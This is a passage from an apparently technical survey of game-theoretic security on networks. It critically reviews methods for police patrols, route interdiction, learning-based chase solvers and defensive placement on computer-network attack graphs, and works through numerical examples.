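| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 56,410 | 29% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 5,730 | 71% | 8% | 20% |

Solving the Ukrainian trip took less than three seconds for every budget, and the largest map took at most 84 seconds. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer want the method to run on handheld devices, but they timed it on a server.

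The fixed routes do so badly partly because the enemy knows them and uses its whole budget on them. The 70% may be too high. According to the same paper, the vehicle on that trip meets one attack at a bridge 86% of the time and no attack otherwise, which would give it a 57% chance. Randomising would still be far better than either fixed route.

Adding up penalties can also hide differences in the vehicle's chance of survival. A guaranteed attack on one bridge and a 50% chance that two bridges are both attacked each have an expected penalty of 3, so the model treats them as equal. But the vehicle survives 50% of the time in the first case and 62.5% in the second. This may explain an odd result on the trip from Twentynine Palms. Against an enemy with a budget of 3, the vehicle got through 38% of the time with the plan made for that budget and 50% of the time with the plan made for a budget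 of 2.

Misjudging the enemy's budget can lower the chance of success. On the Miramar trip, a plan made for a budget of 1 succeeded only 38% of the time against a budget of 6, compared with 70% for the plan made for 6. Overestimating the budget could also hurt, as the plan for 6 succeeded 57% of the time against a budget of 3, compared with 85% for the plan made for 3.

### Multiplying the chances of escape

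A shortest-path search would be just as useful in a chase that ends at the first meeting. Samanta, Kimura and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Solving a Stackelberg game on transportation networks in a dynamic crime scenario*, and Samanta, Kimura and colleagues (2026) refined it in *MLN-EIGS*. Both papers return to the game of the robber and the police cars. They prefer a Stackelberg model to a zero-sum one because it lets the police commit first, but commitment makes no difference here because the robber's payoff is always 1 minus that of the police.

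The method builds a time-expanded network and calculates, for every junction *n* and time *t*, the total probability *P*(*n*, *t*) of the patrol plans that have a car there. It then takes the robber's chance of escape to be

the product of (1 − *P*(*n*, *t*)) over all the junctions and times on his route.

If each vertex has length −log(1 − *P*(*n*, *t*)), the product of the 1 − *P*(*n*, *t*) terms along a route becomes a sum, so Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the highest product. Samanta and colleagues call this an exact attacker oracle.

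The product is correct if the police make a separate random choice at every junction. In the paper's game, they choose one plan at random before the chase and follow it. If a plan meets the route twice, the product counts its risk twice, as in the earlier example of two guards at *a* and *b* who work on the same days. This is not rare, since two police cars may wait on the same road, or one may drive along the robber's road at his speed.

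The product also fails when different plans meet the route at different junctions. The police can draw only one of these plans, so the risks should simply add up, and the product is too low. Suppose the police draw plan X with probability 0.4 and plans Y and Z with probability 0.3 each. The robber can take a west road or an east road:

| Road | Plans that meet the robber | True chance of capture | Chance according to the product |
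|---|---|---|---|
| West | X, at two junctions | 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| East | Y at one junction, Z at another | 0.6 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 |

The oracle sends the robber east, where the police catch him 60% of the time, although he would do better in the west. The police would believe that they catch any robber at least 51% of the time, but they would catch a robber who chose his best response only 40% of the time.

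The 2024 paper calls it a "standard assumption" that meetings are independent, while the later paper introduces the assumption to make the problem tractable. The shortest path is optimal under this assumption, but it may not be the attacker's best reply in the actual game. EIGS avoids this error by removing each patrol plan after its first meeting with the attacker. No known method is both fast and exact, because finding the attacker's best reply is NP-hard in layered games with all-or-nothing payoffs.

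The 2024 algorithm also contained an error at single junctions. It added up the lengths plan by plan, so if two equally likely plans both had a car at the same junction at the same time, it gave the robber a one-in-four chance of getting past, although he was certain to be stopped. The 2026 version correctly adds the probabilities first. Both versions allow only moves at full speed, so the robber cannot wait for a car to leave.

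### The police side and the Kolkata tests

For the police, the method gives every known escape route a colour and looks for a patrol that touches as many colours as possible before time runs out. The car repeatedly goes to the nearest junction with a colour it has not yet touched. This search is fast but does not guarantee a good patrol.

It also treats all known routes as equally likely, whereas a double oracle should respond to the robber's current odds of using each one. Suppose the list holds five routes, and the robber now uses two of them half the time each and has given up the other three. A patrol that crosses the three abandoned routes has a higher colour count than one that crosses the two he uses, but it would catch nobody. The search result need not change until another route joins the list. The algorithm stops when neither side adds anything new, so it may stop while the police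 still have a better patrol available.

Both papers used a map of central Kolkata with 461 junctions and 1,020 one-way streets, and compared the new method with an exact solver built from the integer programs of Zhang and colleagues. In the 2024 paper's six cases, the exact solver took 21 to 24 minutes, while the new method took between 25 seconds and two and a half minutes. Their results matched in five cases. In the sixth, the exact solver's plan always caught the robber, and the new method's plan never did.

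The 2026 paper has 25 cases, but in 13 of them the robber has no way out of the city within the time limit. The exact solver reports these as infeasible. Samanta and colleagues nevertheless give their method's chance of catching him as anything from 0.396 to 0.907, and it is hard to see what these numbers mean if he cannot escape at all. Three of the other 12 cases repeat the settings of an earlier one, which leaves nine distinct chases:

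| Test cases | Chance of capture, exact solver | Chance of capture, MLN-EIGS | Time, exact solver | Time, MLN-EIGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 7 (three different chases) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 to 5.3 s | 0.3 to 0.5 s |
| 2 and 4 (same settings) | 1 | 0.615 and 1 | 7.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 6 | 1 | 0.796 | 15.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 17 and 18 (same settings) | 1 | 1 | 7.4 s | 0.7 s |
| 19 and 21 (same settings) | 1 | 1 and 0.792 | 7.3 s | 0.9 s |
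| 20 | 1 | 0.638 | 5.9 s | 3.2 s |
| 25 | 1 | 0.914 | 8.3 s | 2.0 s |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that their method closely matches the exact solver. In cases 3, 5 and 7, no plan could catch the robber, so agreement there is not evidence of the method's quality. Among the six chases that the police could win, the method matched the exact solver every time only in cases 17 and 18. Cases 2 and 4 have the same settings and the same run times to the millisecond, but their results differ by 0.385, and they do not explain why. The gaps are also hard to interpret, because the method's fractions come from multiplying the chances of escape and the exact solver's figures do not. A fairer test would run the exact attacker program against the police's final odds.

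The new method was two to eleven times faster, but the exact solver needed only 2 to 15 seconds on a map where the 2024 paper reported more than 20 minutes. The papers used different computers and different chases, and neither explains the difference in times. The new method saved less than 13 seconds per case, so these tests give the police little reason to accept an uncertain answer.

Discrepancies like these would be easier to trace if different teams solved the same games. *GUARD* (2025) describes software for building shared test games on time-expanded networks. Users choose the map, the length of the game, the interdiction rule, and how many of each side's resources move or stay still. The software lists every path that fits the time limit, so for small games it can produce the full payoff table, which anyone can use to check a faster method.

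## Experiments with learning and sampling on very large networks

The double oracle can prove that its plan is the best because it searches the whole map for each player's best reply. On larger maps, that search is usually the first step to become infeasible. IGRS++, an exact program for chases in which the police track the attacker in real time, needs a list of every possible escape route. In *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2021), Xue, Zhang and colleagues tried to list these routes for a 15 × 15 grid with a limit of 70 moves, and ran out of memory at 32 gigabytes.

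Learning and sampling methods are meant to work without the list. They simulate a very large number of games and adjust a neural network's weights after each batch. The user can stop at any time and use the current plan, but has no proof that it is close to the best possible.

### How far a plan is from equilibrium

The usual measure of how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium is the *duality gap*, or *exploitability*. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other player's strategy stays fixed. The gap is zero exactly when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

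In the example with two roads, one checkpoint and a target worth 10, suppose the police guard the north road with probability 0.7 and the attacker goes north with probability 0.6. The attacker's expected payoff is then 4.6. If he always went south, he would expect 7, a gain of 2.4. If the police always guarded the north road, their expected loss would fall to 4, a gain of 0.6. The gap is the sum of these gains, 3. It also equals 7 − 4, because the current payoff cancels out in a zero-sum game.

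The value of this game is 5, so the police's plan is 2 worse than it should be and the attacker's is 1 worse. The gap always splits in this way, which means that a defender with a gap of 3 loses at most 3 more than necessary. (Some authors halve the sum, or count only one player's share.)

### Learning to chase

The earlier learning methods assume that the police track the attacker by GPS and can redirect their cars at every junction, while the attacker knows only where the cars started. The police then need a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation.

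Xue and colleagues built their program, NSG-NFSP, on *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly finds a best reply to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Each player has two neural networks. One learns a best reply by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*), and the other learns to imitate the average of all the player's best replies so far, which is the player's plan.

The main obstacle is the number of joint moves the police can make. Four cars on a map with 100 junctions can occupy 100 million combinations of junctions, far too many for a network with one output per combination. NSG-NFSP instead gives the network the current situation and one legal joint move, and the network returns a score for that pair. If four streets meet at each car's junction, it has to score only 256 joint moves. The attacker chooses an exit or a whole route at the start, which reduces the training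 time spent on routes that lead nowhere.

On a map of Singapore's main roads with 372 junctions, NSG-NFSP controlled four cars and had up to 30 moves to stop the attacker. It succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 2% for cars that moved at random. Cars that always took the shortest route towards the attacker never stopped him. Training took about a week and five million simulated games.

*NSGZero* (Xue, An and Yeo, 2022) plans the police's moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. Before every move, it simulates a number of possible continuations, guided by three neural networks. One predicts the attacker's next move, another estimates the police's chance of winning from a position, and the third suggests promising moves. Each police car keeps its own statistics and picks its own move, so eight cars at four-way junctions have 32 options to examine in total,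 compared with 65,536 under joint control.

On a 7 × 7 grid, NSGZero guaranteed a capture rate of about 88% after 100,000 games, while NSG-NFSP guaranteed 54% after a million. This comparison is sound because the grid was small enough for the researchers to try every escape route. On the Singapore map with eight cars, NSGZero reached 41%, compared with 26% for random moves. Both programs trained for only 100,000 games on the city maps, a fiftieth of what NSG-NFSP had in 2021, so those results measure how fast the programs learn and are weak evidence of how well they would eventually play.

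A third approach keeps the double oracle but replaces its exact searches with training. In *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), each round trains a new policy against the opponent's current mixture and adds it to the list. Training from scratch in every round is slow, so a 2023 method, Pretrained PSRO, trains one starting policy against many randomly chosen attackers and adapts it in each round. It still takes an hour or two for a 10 × 10 grid, and it has to start again if the next robbery happens somewhere else.

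Li, Černý and colleagues (2024) designed *Grasper* to handle the chase after any robbery with a single program. One network condenses the map, the exits and the starting positions into a short list of numbers. Another, a *hypernetwork*, turns this list into the settings of a policy for that chase, and a few rounds of PSRO refine the policy. Grasper trained on 1,000 chases. On a 10 × 10 grid with five cars, it then caught the attacker about 95% of the time in chases from the training set and 72% in new ones.

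Two choices in the test make these figures less impressive. Li and colleagues picked the familiar chases from those in which Grasper already did well before refinement, which favors Grasper in the comparison with other methods. They picked the new chases from those in which it did badly. The attacker also always took a shortest path to his chosen exit. Li and colleagues call this the worst case for the police, which is plausible when the police start behind him but not when they can wait for him along that path.

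### The same chases for every program

The published version of *GraphChase* (August 2026) runs five such programs on one platform. The fifth, CFR-MIX, adapts a method that researchers developed for poker. The most informative tests use 7 × 7 grids with four cars, on which the exits and starting places are arranged so that the best possible capture rate is known:

| Program | Best possible: 50% | Best possible: 100% |
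|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PSRO | 49% | 98% |
| Grasper | 48% | 98% |
| NSG-NFSP | 44% | 64% |
| NSGZero | 33% | 100% |
| CFR-MIX | 21% | 23% |

The ranking changed on city maps. In Manhattan, with 620 junctions, Grasper reached 59%, NSG-NFSP 41%, Pretrained PSRO 13% and NSGZero under 1%. Around Times Square, all four stayed below 1%. Nobody computed the best possible rate for that map, so the programs may have failed to find a good strategy, or the police may have had no chance of catching the attacker.

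The GraphChase researchers also tested policies trained for chases of four moves on chases of eight. On the grid where capture should be certain, Pretrained PSRO's capture rate fell from 99.6% to 7.7%. They interpret this as a lack of robustness, but part of the fall may occur because more time also opens longer escape routes, so even the best policy for eight moves might catch fewer attackers.

None of the programs finished training on a 100 × 100 grid in several days. On a 30 × 30 grid, one run was still listing escape routes after two days. The programs had kept this list so that the attacker could choose among whole routes.

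### Tree-based stochastic optimisation

In November 2025, *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* presented TSO, a method that needs neither a list of routes nor a best-response oracle. The paper returns to the setting in which police choose their checkpoints in advance and do not move them.

TSO treats a route as a series of choices, first where to start and then which street to take at each intersection. These choices form a tree in which each complete route ends at its own leaf, and a route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its choices. If the attacker starts at A half the time, turns left there with probability 0.4 and then has only one way on, that route has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The program builds an allocation the same way, picking a street for the first checkpoint, then one for the second given the first,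 and so on, so it can learn to keep two checkpoints off the same route.

A neural network takes the choices made so far and returns the odds for the next one, so the computer never builds the tree. For the attacker, the network needs only one output for each street at the intersection with the most streets. The program blocks any street that would lead back to a place already visited or leave no way to reach a target. The odds depend on the whole route so far, so the attacker can take earlier turns into account.

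**The loss.** Training makes a number called the *loss* smaller step by step. TSO borrows its loss from Meng and colleagues, who started from a simple fact about equilibria: if a player uses every option with some probability, all the options must pay the same, since otherwise the player would shift towards the better ones. Most equilibria leave many options unused, so the method adds a small bonus for spreading the odds, with weight τ. Every option then gets some probability, and τ shrinks as training goes on. For option *k*, with payoff *u*ₖ and probability *x*ₖ, define

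*F*ₖ = −*u*ₖ + τ × log *x*ₖ and *g*ₖ = *F*ₖ − (the average of *F* over the options).

The loss is the sum of *g*ₖ × *x*ₖ over both players' options, and the program treats each *g*ₖ as a fixed number when it works out which way to adjust the odds. In the example with two roads, an attacker who picks a road by coin toss against police who guard the north 70% of the time gets 3 in the north and 7 in the south. Ignoring τ, *g* is 2 for the north and −2 for the south, so the next step moves him towards the south. Training stops changing the odds when every *g*ₖ is zero. The size of the loss doesn't show how far the odds are from equilibrium, so the researchers still have to measure the duality gap separately.

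In the tree, the program adjusts the probabilities of branches rather than of whole routes. The researchers proved that this doesn't change the resting points of training, because each route ends in a branch that no other route uses. The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches a resting point.

There are too many routes to add up the loss over all of them, so TSO estimates it from 100 simulated games per step. A route that happens to do well in a few early batches can gain probability until the neural network chooses it almost always. After that, the network hardly adjusts when the route does badly, because the sensitivity of a probability *y* to the network's output is *y* × (1 − *y*), which is 0.25 at *y* = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at *y* = 0.99.

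TSO therefore draws twice for each player, the second time from the options that remain after the first draw. It plays each player's second draw against the opponent's first and uses the result to adjust the odds. An option with probability 0.99 is nearly always drawn first, so the adjustments go mostly to the other options. On average, this multiplies each option's adjustment by 1 minus its probability. The estimate is then no longer strictly unbiased, but the resting points do not change. In the one game where the researchers tried training without the second draw, it got stuck on a poor plan.

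**The tests.** The researchers used these games, in most of which every target is worth the same:

| Game | Vertices | Edges | Routes | Checkpoints | Allocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | 16 | 40 | 92 | 2 | 121 |
| M-1 | 64 | 300 | 1,955 | 1 | 150 |
| M-2 | 64 | 300 | 6,468 | 1 | 150 |
| M-3 | 64 | 300 | 20,029 | 1 | 150 |
| M-4 | 64 | 300 | 513 | 2 | 22,500 |
| L-1 | 10,000 | 31,660 | too many to list | 1 | 31,660 |

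The experiments compared TSO with PSRO and with a version of TSO that uses the same loss without the tree, so that its network has one output for every route or allocation. The version without the tree did slightly better on S-1. On the four medium games the two versions reached similar gaps, but TSO reached them faster. PSRO did much worse throughout. In a timed run of two million simulated games on S-1, TSO reached a gap of 0.07 in 19 minutes and PSRO reached 0.48 in 88 minutes. If the target is worth 1, the attacker gets 1 for getting through and −1 for being caught, so a gap of 0.07 corresponds to 3.5 percentage points in the chance of getting through.

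TSO's gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.04 as the number of checkpoints rose from two to five, though each checkpoint had only ten possible streets. TSO also stayed close to the version without the tree when the targets were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and when each checkpoint's street was chosen without knowledge of the other choices.

The result depends heavily on the training settings. On S-1, different choices of τ and of how fast it shrinks gave gaps from 0.028 to 0.302. On a small map, a user can easily compute the gap and pick good settings, but where the gap can't be computed, the user can't tell a plan with a gap of 0.3 from one with a gap of 0.03.

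For L-1, the researchers considered the gap impractical to compute, so they had the trained players compete instead. TSO's defender stopped TSO's attacker in 25% of 1,000 games and the other attackers in 27% to 32%. PSRO's defender and the two random defenders rarely stopped an attacker. Training took four days for TSO and about two weeks for PSRO.

With one checkpoint, however, L-1 is an easy game. The attacker's risk is the sum of the coverage probabilities along his route, so his best reply is a shortest path of at most 100 streets, which a computer finds in a few million simple steps. The defender's best reply is to guard the street the attacker uses most, which one can estimate by sampling his routes. The gap could therefore have been estimated. The game could also have been solved, since SNARES solved the road network of Mumbai, which is almost as large, with one checkpoint in under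 half a minute.

An exact linear program could also have solved the smaller games, whose payoff tables have at most about 11.5 million entries. TSO is meant for games with both many checkpoints and many routes, but the tests include no large game of that kind. The tests provide good evidence that TSO beats PSRO under equal conditions, but none that it beats the exact solvers.

### Checking a plan when the best reply is hard to find

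A police force mainly wants to know how badly its plan can do, which requires knowing the attacker's best reply. A weaker attacker makes the plan look better than it is. GraphChase shows this on a map of Mumbai with realistic travel times. A simple rule that sends each car to the most threatened exit it can reach in time caught two scripted attackers in all of 1,000 games, but it caught an attacker trained by reinforcement learning in only 2.9% of them.

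Researchers have used several substitutes for the attacker's exact best reply. For NSG-NFSP, they trained an attacker against the finished police plan. For NSGZero, they added all the shortest paths and reported the lowest capture rate they found. Both methods give an upper limit on the capture rate the police can count on, because a better attacker could lower it.

GraphChase measures its results by "pseudo worst-case utility", which samples several routes to each exit, averages the capture rate for each exit and reports the lowest average. The averaging can make a plan look safer than it is. If the police always catch an attacker on nine of the ten routes to an exit and never on the tenth, the measure gives about 90%, but an attacker who knows the plan can take the tenth route and always escape.

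An upper limit is more useful, because it guarantees that no attacker can do better. An integer-program solver provides one even if it stops early, because it keeps a bound on the best possible result. Solving a simplified problem can also provide one. In *Contested Route Planning*, where the opponent attacks roads within a budget, Černý and colleagues note that the opponent's problem becomes easy if partial attacks are possible. Suppose there are two roads, and attacking either one takes 2 units of the budget and does 0.8 damage on average. With a budget of 3, the opponent can attack only one road and do 0.8 damage. Partial attacks would raise the total to 1.2, so a planner who solves only the easy problem knows that the damage is at most 1.2.

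### Fairer test games

Even a correct gap means little if the test games are unlike real ones. Security researchers can copy a street map, but agencies rarely publish what their targets are worth, so many experiments use random values. *GUARD* takes the values from public data instead. Its anti-poaching games put targets where GPS collars recorded elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Its city games use power, medical, school, court and police sites in New York, and give each site the value

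*W* × (log(*P* + 1))^α,

where *W* is a weight for the type of site, *P* is the population nearby from the census, and α sets how much population counts.

The GUARD researchers proved that random games can be too easy for a defender who commits first. Suppose every payoff is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the defender commits to a single one of her *n* options. The attacker's reply depends only on his own payoffs, so her payoff from each option is still a random number between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). With 99 options that is 0.99, so she has almost nothing to gain by randomising.

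Their experiments support this. In a game with 23 targets in Manhattan's Chinatown, where one patrol can cover several targets, the best commitment mixed 14 pure strategies, gave the defender a payoff of −0.41 and took 838 seconds to compute. With random target values, the best commitment used one pure strategy, gave her −0.01 and took 116 seconds. When the researchers also randomized which targets each patrol could cover, the computation took less than two seconds.

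In zero-sum games, by contrast, equilibria of the realistic games used only about 40% to 70% as many strategies as those of random payoff tables, and the double oracle and similar methods generally converged faster on the realistic games. Tests on random tables can therefore understate a solver's performance in zero-sum games and overstate it in the other kind.

GUARD supplies ready-made games in standard formats, along with several solvers. Its target values depend partly on judgement because the user chooses the weights, and the Lobéké data cover only six elephants between 2002 and 2007. In the ready-made security games, the attacker appears at the target. The software must list every patrol, which limits it to small maps and short games. GUARD's target values can still be used in larger simulations, including GraphChase, where every exit is currently worth the same to the attacker.

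## Case studies on computer networks

An intruder in a company's computer system also follows a route. He might trick an employee into revealing a password, log in to that employee's computer, go on to a file server and finish at the customer database. Security engineers draw the possibilities as an *attack graph*. Its vertices are machines, or states such as "the intruder can log in to the file server", and its edges are the steps that lead from one to another. The parts of the game correspond as follows:

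| Part of the game | On a road map | In a computer network |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Street or intersection | Attack step, machine or state |
| Route | Drive from the coast to a building | Steps from an entry point to a target |
| Target | Building | Database or control system |
| Defender's resource | Checkpoint | Patch, monitor or inspection |

A patch stays in place and an intruder can detect it by scanning the network, so randomizing patches would not keep the attacker guessing. The defender can still move monitors around or inspect at random. Modeling a network also takes more work than modeling streets, because someone has to construct an attack graph, which may be enormous. If 30 facts about a system can each be true or false, the system has about a billion possible states.

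### Removing steps from the attacker's plan

*Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) describes the attacker as a planner with a list of possible actions, which avoids drawing the whole attack graph. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold first, and effects. In the paper's example, an attacker with a boot disc can either break into a building and start a machine from the disc or scan the network for weaknesses. The defender buys *mitigations*, each of which removes one or more actions from the attacker's list. The attacker then chooses the plan that maximizes the value of the goals he reaches minus the cost of his actions.

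Suppose a database is worth 10 to the attacker, and the defender loses 10 if he reaches it. He can steal a password at a cost of 2, exploit a flaw in the web server at a cost of 4, or burgle the office at a cost of 12. The defender can block any of these for 3 each. She should block the password theft and the web server exploit, for a total of 6, and leave the burglary unblocked, because the attacker would not pay 12 to gain 10.

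Letchford and Vorobeychik find the best mitigations with an integer program that has a yes-or-no unknown for each mitigation and for each attacker action at each time step. It minimises the defender's loss plus her spending. The attacker's reply must be a workable plan without blocked steps, and for every plan *p* that he could make,

payoff of the reply ≥ payoff of *p* − *Z* × *δ*ₚ,

where *δ*ₚ is 1 if a mitigation blocks some step of *p* and 0 if not, and *Z* is a very large number. If *p* is still open, the reply has to be at least as good for the attacker as *p*. If *p* is blocked, the inequality has no effect.

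There are far too many plans to write down all these inequalities. *Constraint generation* starts with none and adds them as they turn out to matter. It is the attacker's half of the double oracle, with the difference that the defender's mitigations never need a list. In the example it takes three rounds:

| Round | Listed plans | Steps the defender blocks | Her cost in the program | Attacker's true best reply |
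|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0 | Password (profit 8) |
| 2 | Password | Password | 3 | Web server (profit 6) |
| 3 | Password, web server | Both | 6 | Stay away (profit 0) |

In round 3 the attacker has no better reply than the one in the program, so the mitigations are optimal.

The problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even when each mitigation removes a single action, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore also tried a greedy rule. For each goal in the attacker's best plan, the rule finds the cheapest steps to remove. It lets the attacker replan after each removal and keeps the best removal if it saves more than it costs. In the database example, the rule blocks nothing, because blocking the password costs 3 and saves nothing when the attacker turns to the web server instead. The defender therefore loses 10 instead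 of 6.

The tests used 20 "pathways" problems from a 2006 international planning competition, with 46 to 490 attacker actions and up to 27 goals. These problems model chains of biochemical reactions, not computer networks. Constraint generation could not solve most of them when it used an exact planner in every round. It became practical when it used SGPlan, a fast planner that doesn't guarantee the best plan, and then checked the final answer with an exact planner. All but one problem then took between 10 and 100 seconds. This was much less time than the exact planner needed to find the attacker's best plan on the undefended problem. The researchers attribute the difference to the blocked steps, which leave fewer plans to search.

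The greedy rule came very close to the optimum on these problems. On the larger ones, it used about a tenth of the memory but was often slower. Substitutes like the password and the web server evidently did little to worsen its results here, but the rule could do much worse on a network with many interchangeable ways in.

The basic model assumes that every action works and that the defender knows what the attacker can do. Failed actions are easy to add if the attacker can keep trying, because an action that costs 2 and works half the time costs 4 on average. To account for uncertainty about the attacker, the researchers planned against nine attacker types with different starting abilities. On three of four small problems, merging all nine into one type gave the defender nearly as good a result as treating them separately.

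### Inspecting packets without slowing the network

Packet inspection gives the defender back her lottery. In the game of Vaněk and colleagues, the attacker knows the fraction *x*ᵢ of packets that machine *i* inspects. If *f*ᵢ is the traffic through machine *i*, the defender must satisfy

Σ *x*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the amount of inspection that the network can tolerate. The routing protocol determines the path between any two computers. The attacker therefore only chooses a target for each computer he controls, or leaves that computer idle. If the defender detects a packet, she blocks the computer that sent it, which costs him a penalty.

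In an example from Vaněk and colleagues' paper, the attacker controls two computers and can strike one of two targets, worth 2 and 6. Three machines can inspect packets, and their traffic is 5, 3 and 5. The defender's inspection budget is 6, and the attacker's penalty for being caught is 1. The plan presented as optimal inspects 85.7% of packets at the second machine and 68.6% at the third. The attacker then strikes the more valuable target for an expected profit of only 0.001, and the defender expects to lose 0.858. If she instead inspects 86% at the second machine and 68.4% at the third, she stays within the budget and every attack has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker does not attack and her loss falls to zero.

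The exact method quickly becomes impractical because it solves a nonlinear program for each attacker strategy. With five computers and five targets, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 strategies, counting the option to leave a computer idle. Vaněk and colleagues therefore wrote an approximate algorithm, Grande, which ignores the penalty, making the game zero-sum. In each round, Grande finds the attacker's best attack against the current inspection rates, then slightly raises the rate at the machine where this prevents the most loss per inspected packet. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

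Grande's guarantee of at least 63% of the best result in the zero-sum game relies on diminishing returns, as with the greedy search in SNARES. The guarantee does not cover games with a penalty. It also requires the attacker's best attack in every round, and the routine that searches for this attack can fail to find it. The routine assigns computers to targets one pair at a time, always taking the largest immediate gain. Suppose two targets are worth 10 each. Computer A reaches the first target undetected with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, while computer B can reach only the first, with probability 0.85. The routine sends A to the first target and then has only the first left for B, for a total of 9.85. Sending A to the second target and B to the first would yield 16.5. The published proof that the routine is exact overlooks that each computer can attack only one target.

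The measured errors are therefore better evidence than the bound. The researchers ran Grande on 50 *scale-free* networks, in which a few machines have very many connections, with two attacking computers and two targets. They measured error as the defender's extra loss compared with the best plan, as a share of the targets' total value. The average error was below 10% with steps of 1%, and below 5% with steps of 0.1%. With steps of 10%, the plans ranged from nearly optimal to useless. Even a 10% error can be serious. If the targets are worth 100 in total and the best plan loses 5, a plan with a 10% error loses 15.

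Grande solved games with 20 attacking computers and four targets in seconds, while the exact program needed over three minutes for three attacking computers and three targets. The largest test, with 2,000 machines, 200 attacking computers and 20 targets, took about 50 hours, and the error at that size is unknown.

### What the intruder knows

Defenders often begin to act only after a break-in. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, assume that the intruder is already in the network and that the defender doesn't know where. She treats every vertex except the targets as equally likely, places a fixed number of detectors that never miss, and redeploys them at random times. The intruder takes two steps on average between redeployments, so the next event is a step with probability 2/3. He completes at least *n* steps before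 the next redeployment with probability (2/3)ⁿ, which is 44% for two steps and 13% for five. The payoff is his chance of reaching a target before the next redeployment without meeting a detector.

Kouam and Rass computed the best placement under three assumptions about what he knows:

- **He knows where the detectors are.** This is more than he learns under commitment to a random plan, where the day's draw stays secret.
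- **He knows nothing.** He considers a detector equally likely at every vertex. Each extra step then reduces his chances by the same factor, so he takes a shortest route, which the defender can predict.
- **He has beliefs about the detectors.** The defender may have planted them by leaking information, but doesn't know them exactly. She draws many sets of beliefs at random, works out his route for each, and picks the placement with the lowest average success.

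A small example shows how a defender can benefit from planting a false belief. An intruder has an 80% chance of arriving in time by either of two short routes, one through B and one through C, and a 35% chance by a longer route. The defender has one detector. If the intruder knows where it is, he succeeds 80% of the time. If a leak convinces him that it is more likely to be at B, he goes through C, and a detector there is certain to catch him. (Kouam and Rass send him through B at this step, but C is the better route by their own formula.) If he realises the leak is false, he goes through B and again has an 80% chance.

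The case studies apply the method to three attack graphs. One, with 16 vertices and 24 edges, describes the MiR100, a robot that carries goods around factories and warehouses. This graph has few alternative routes. From one entry point, for example, the intruder can reach a certain target only through vertex 7. All three assumptions led to the same five detector positions. The intruder succeeded 2.5% of the time against these detectors and 16.7% of the time when the defender guarded the shortest routes.

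The largest graph, with 33 vertices and 57 edges, describes Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable practice system that resembles a social media site. It has four largely separate lines of attack, and no single vertex lies on all of them. The three assumptions produced different placements on this graph. The best placements reduced the intruder's success from about 37.5% with one detector to 9% with five. Placing five detectors on the shortest routes only reduced it to 27.5%, because the intruder moved to a parallel route. One of the most useful positions was a database on two of the lines of attack. The third graph, for a robot arm, has only nine vertices, and the best detectors were the ones closest to the targets.

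The three graphs show that the intruder's knowledge can change the best placement in one network but not in another. They are too few to show how common either case is, and they are weak evidence about the cause. Kouam and Rass point to the number of alternative routes, which is plausible, but the MiR100 and Unguard graphs also differ in size and in their numbers of entry points and targets. A better test would add routes to the MiR100 graph one at a time and recompute the placements.

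The percentages also depend on the assumed speeds. An intruder who takes five steps per visit completes five steps 40% of the time instead of 13%, which makes detours more attractive. The agreement on the MiR100 graph might not hold under such a change.

The graphs are also uncertain. The graph for Unguard came from an AI tool whose different agents produce different graphs of the same system. A defender using the model gets no warning about a route that the graph leaves out.

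### Fixed or random monitoring

Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements because, they argue, administrators find random ones hard to carry out. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (August 2026) covers both fixed and random placements. The defender chooses among three types of sensor for each corridor of a site, with detection probabilities of about 0.30, 0.58 and 0.76, and must stay within limits on cost, false alarms and the load on a shared server. The attacker can go for several targets at once.

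Suppose two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. Each time the attacker reaches a target, he gains 3 and the defender loses 1. Each time she detects him, he loses 1 and she gains 1. If the sensor always stays on one route, he uses only the other, and her payoff is −1. If she places it by coin toss, he gains 1 on average from an attempt on either route, so he uses both. One attempt then succeeds and the other fails, and her payoff is 0. Randomising helps her in this case because it leads him to try the route with the sensor as well.

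Against fixed sensors, the attacker's best route is a shortest path, as in other games with imperfect detection, so a program can evaluate a placement almost instantly. The researchers' program for fixed sensors, RADAR, starts with the strongest sensor everywhere, downgrades sensors until the placement respects the limits, and then tries upgrades and swaps. Compared with exact answers in 3,500 cases on graphs of four to eight vertices, RADAR found the optimum in 47%. Its average shortfall was 3.6% of the range of possible defender payoffs, and its worst was 48%.

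A greedy rule that starts with no sensors and adds the best one each time fell short by 43% on average. It did particularly badly on diamond-shaped graphs, where routes run side by side. There it tried only five or nine placements before stopping, so it apparently never placed a sensor. A sensor on only one of two parallel routes diverts the attacker to the other, just as blocking the password diverts him to the web server.

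For random monitoring, the researchers used a variant of the double oracle that searches for new placements and routes with fast approximate methods. On 1,000 small games, its payoffs for the defender differed from the exact ones by less than 0.5% of the payoff range on average, although the difference was 15.7% in one game. They also tested an attacker who considers only the routes that are best against some single placement. These routes included his best reply to the defender's random plan in only 54% of cases.

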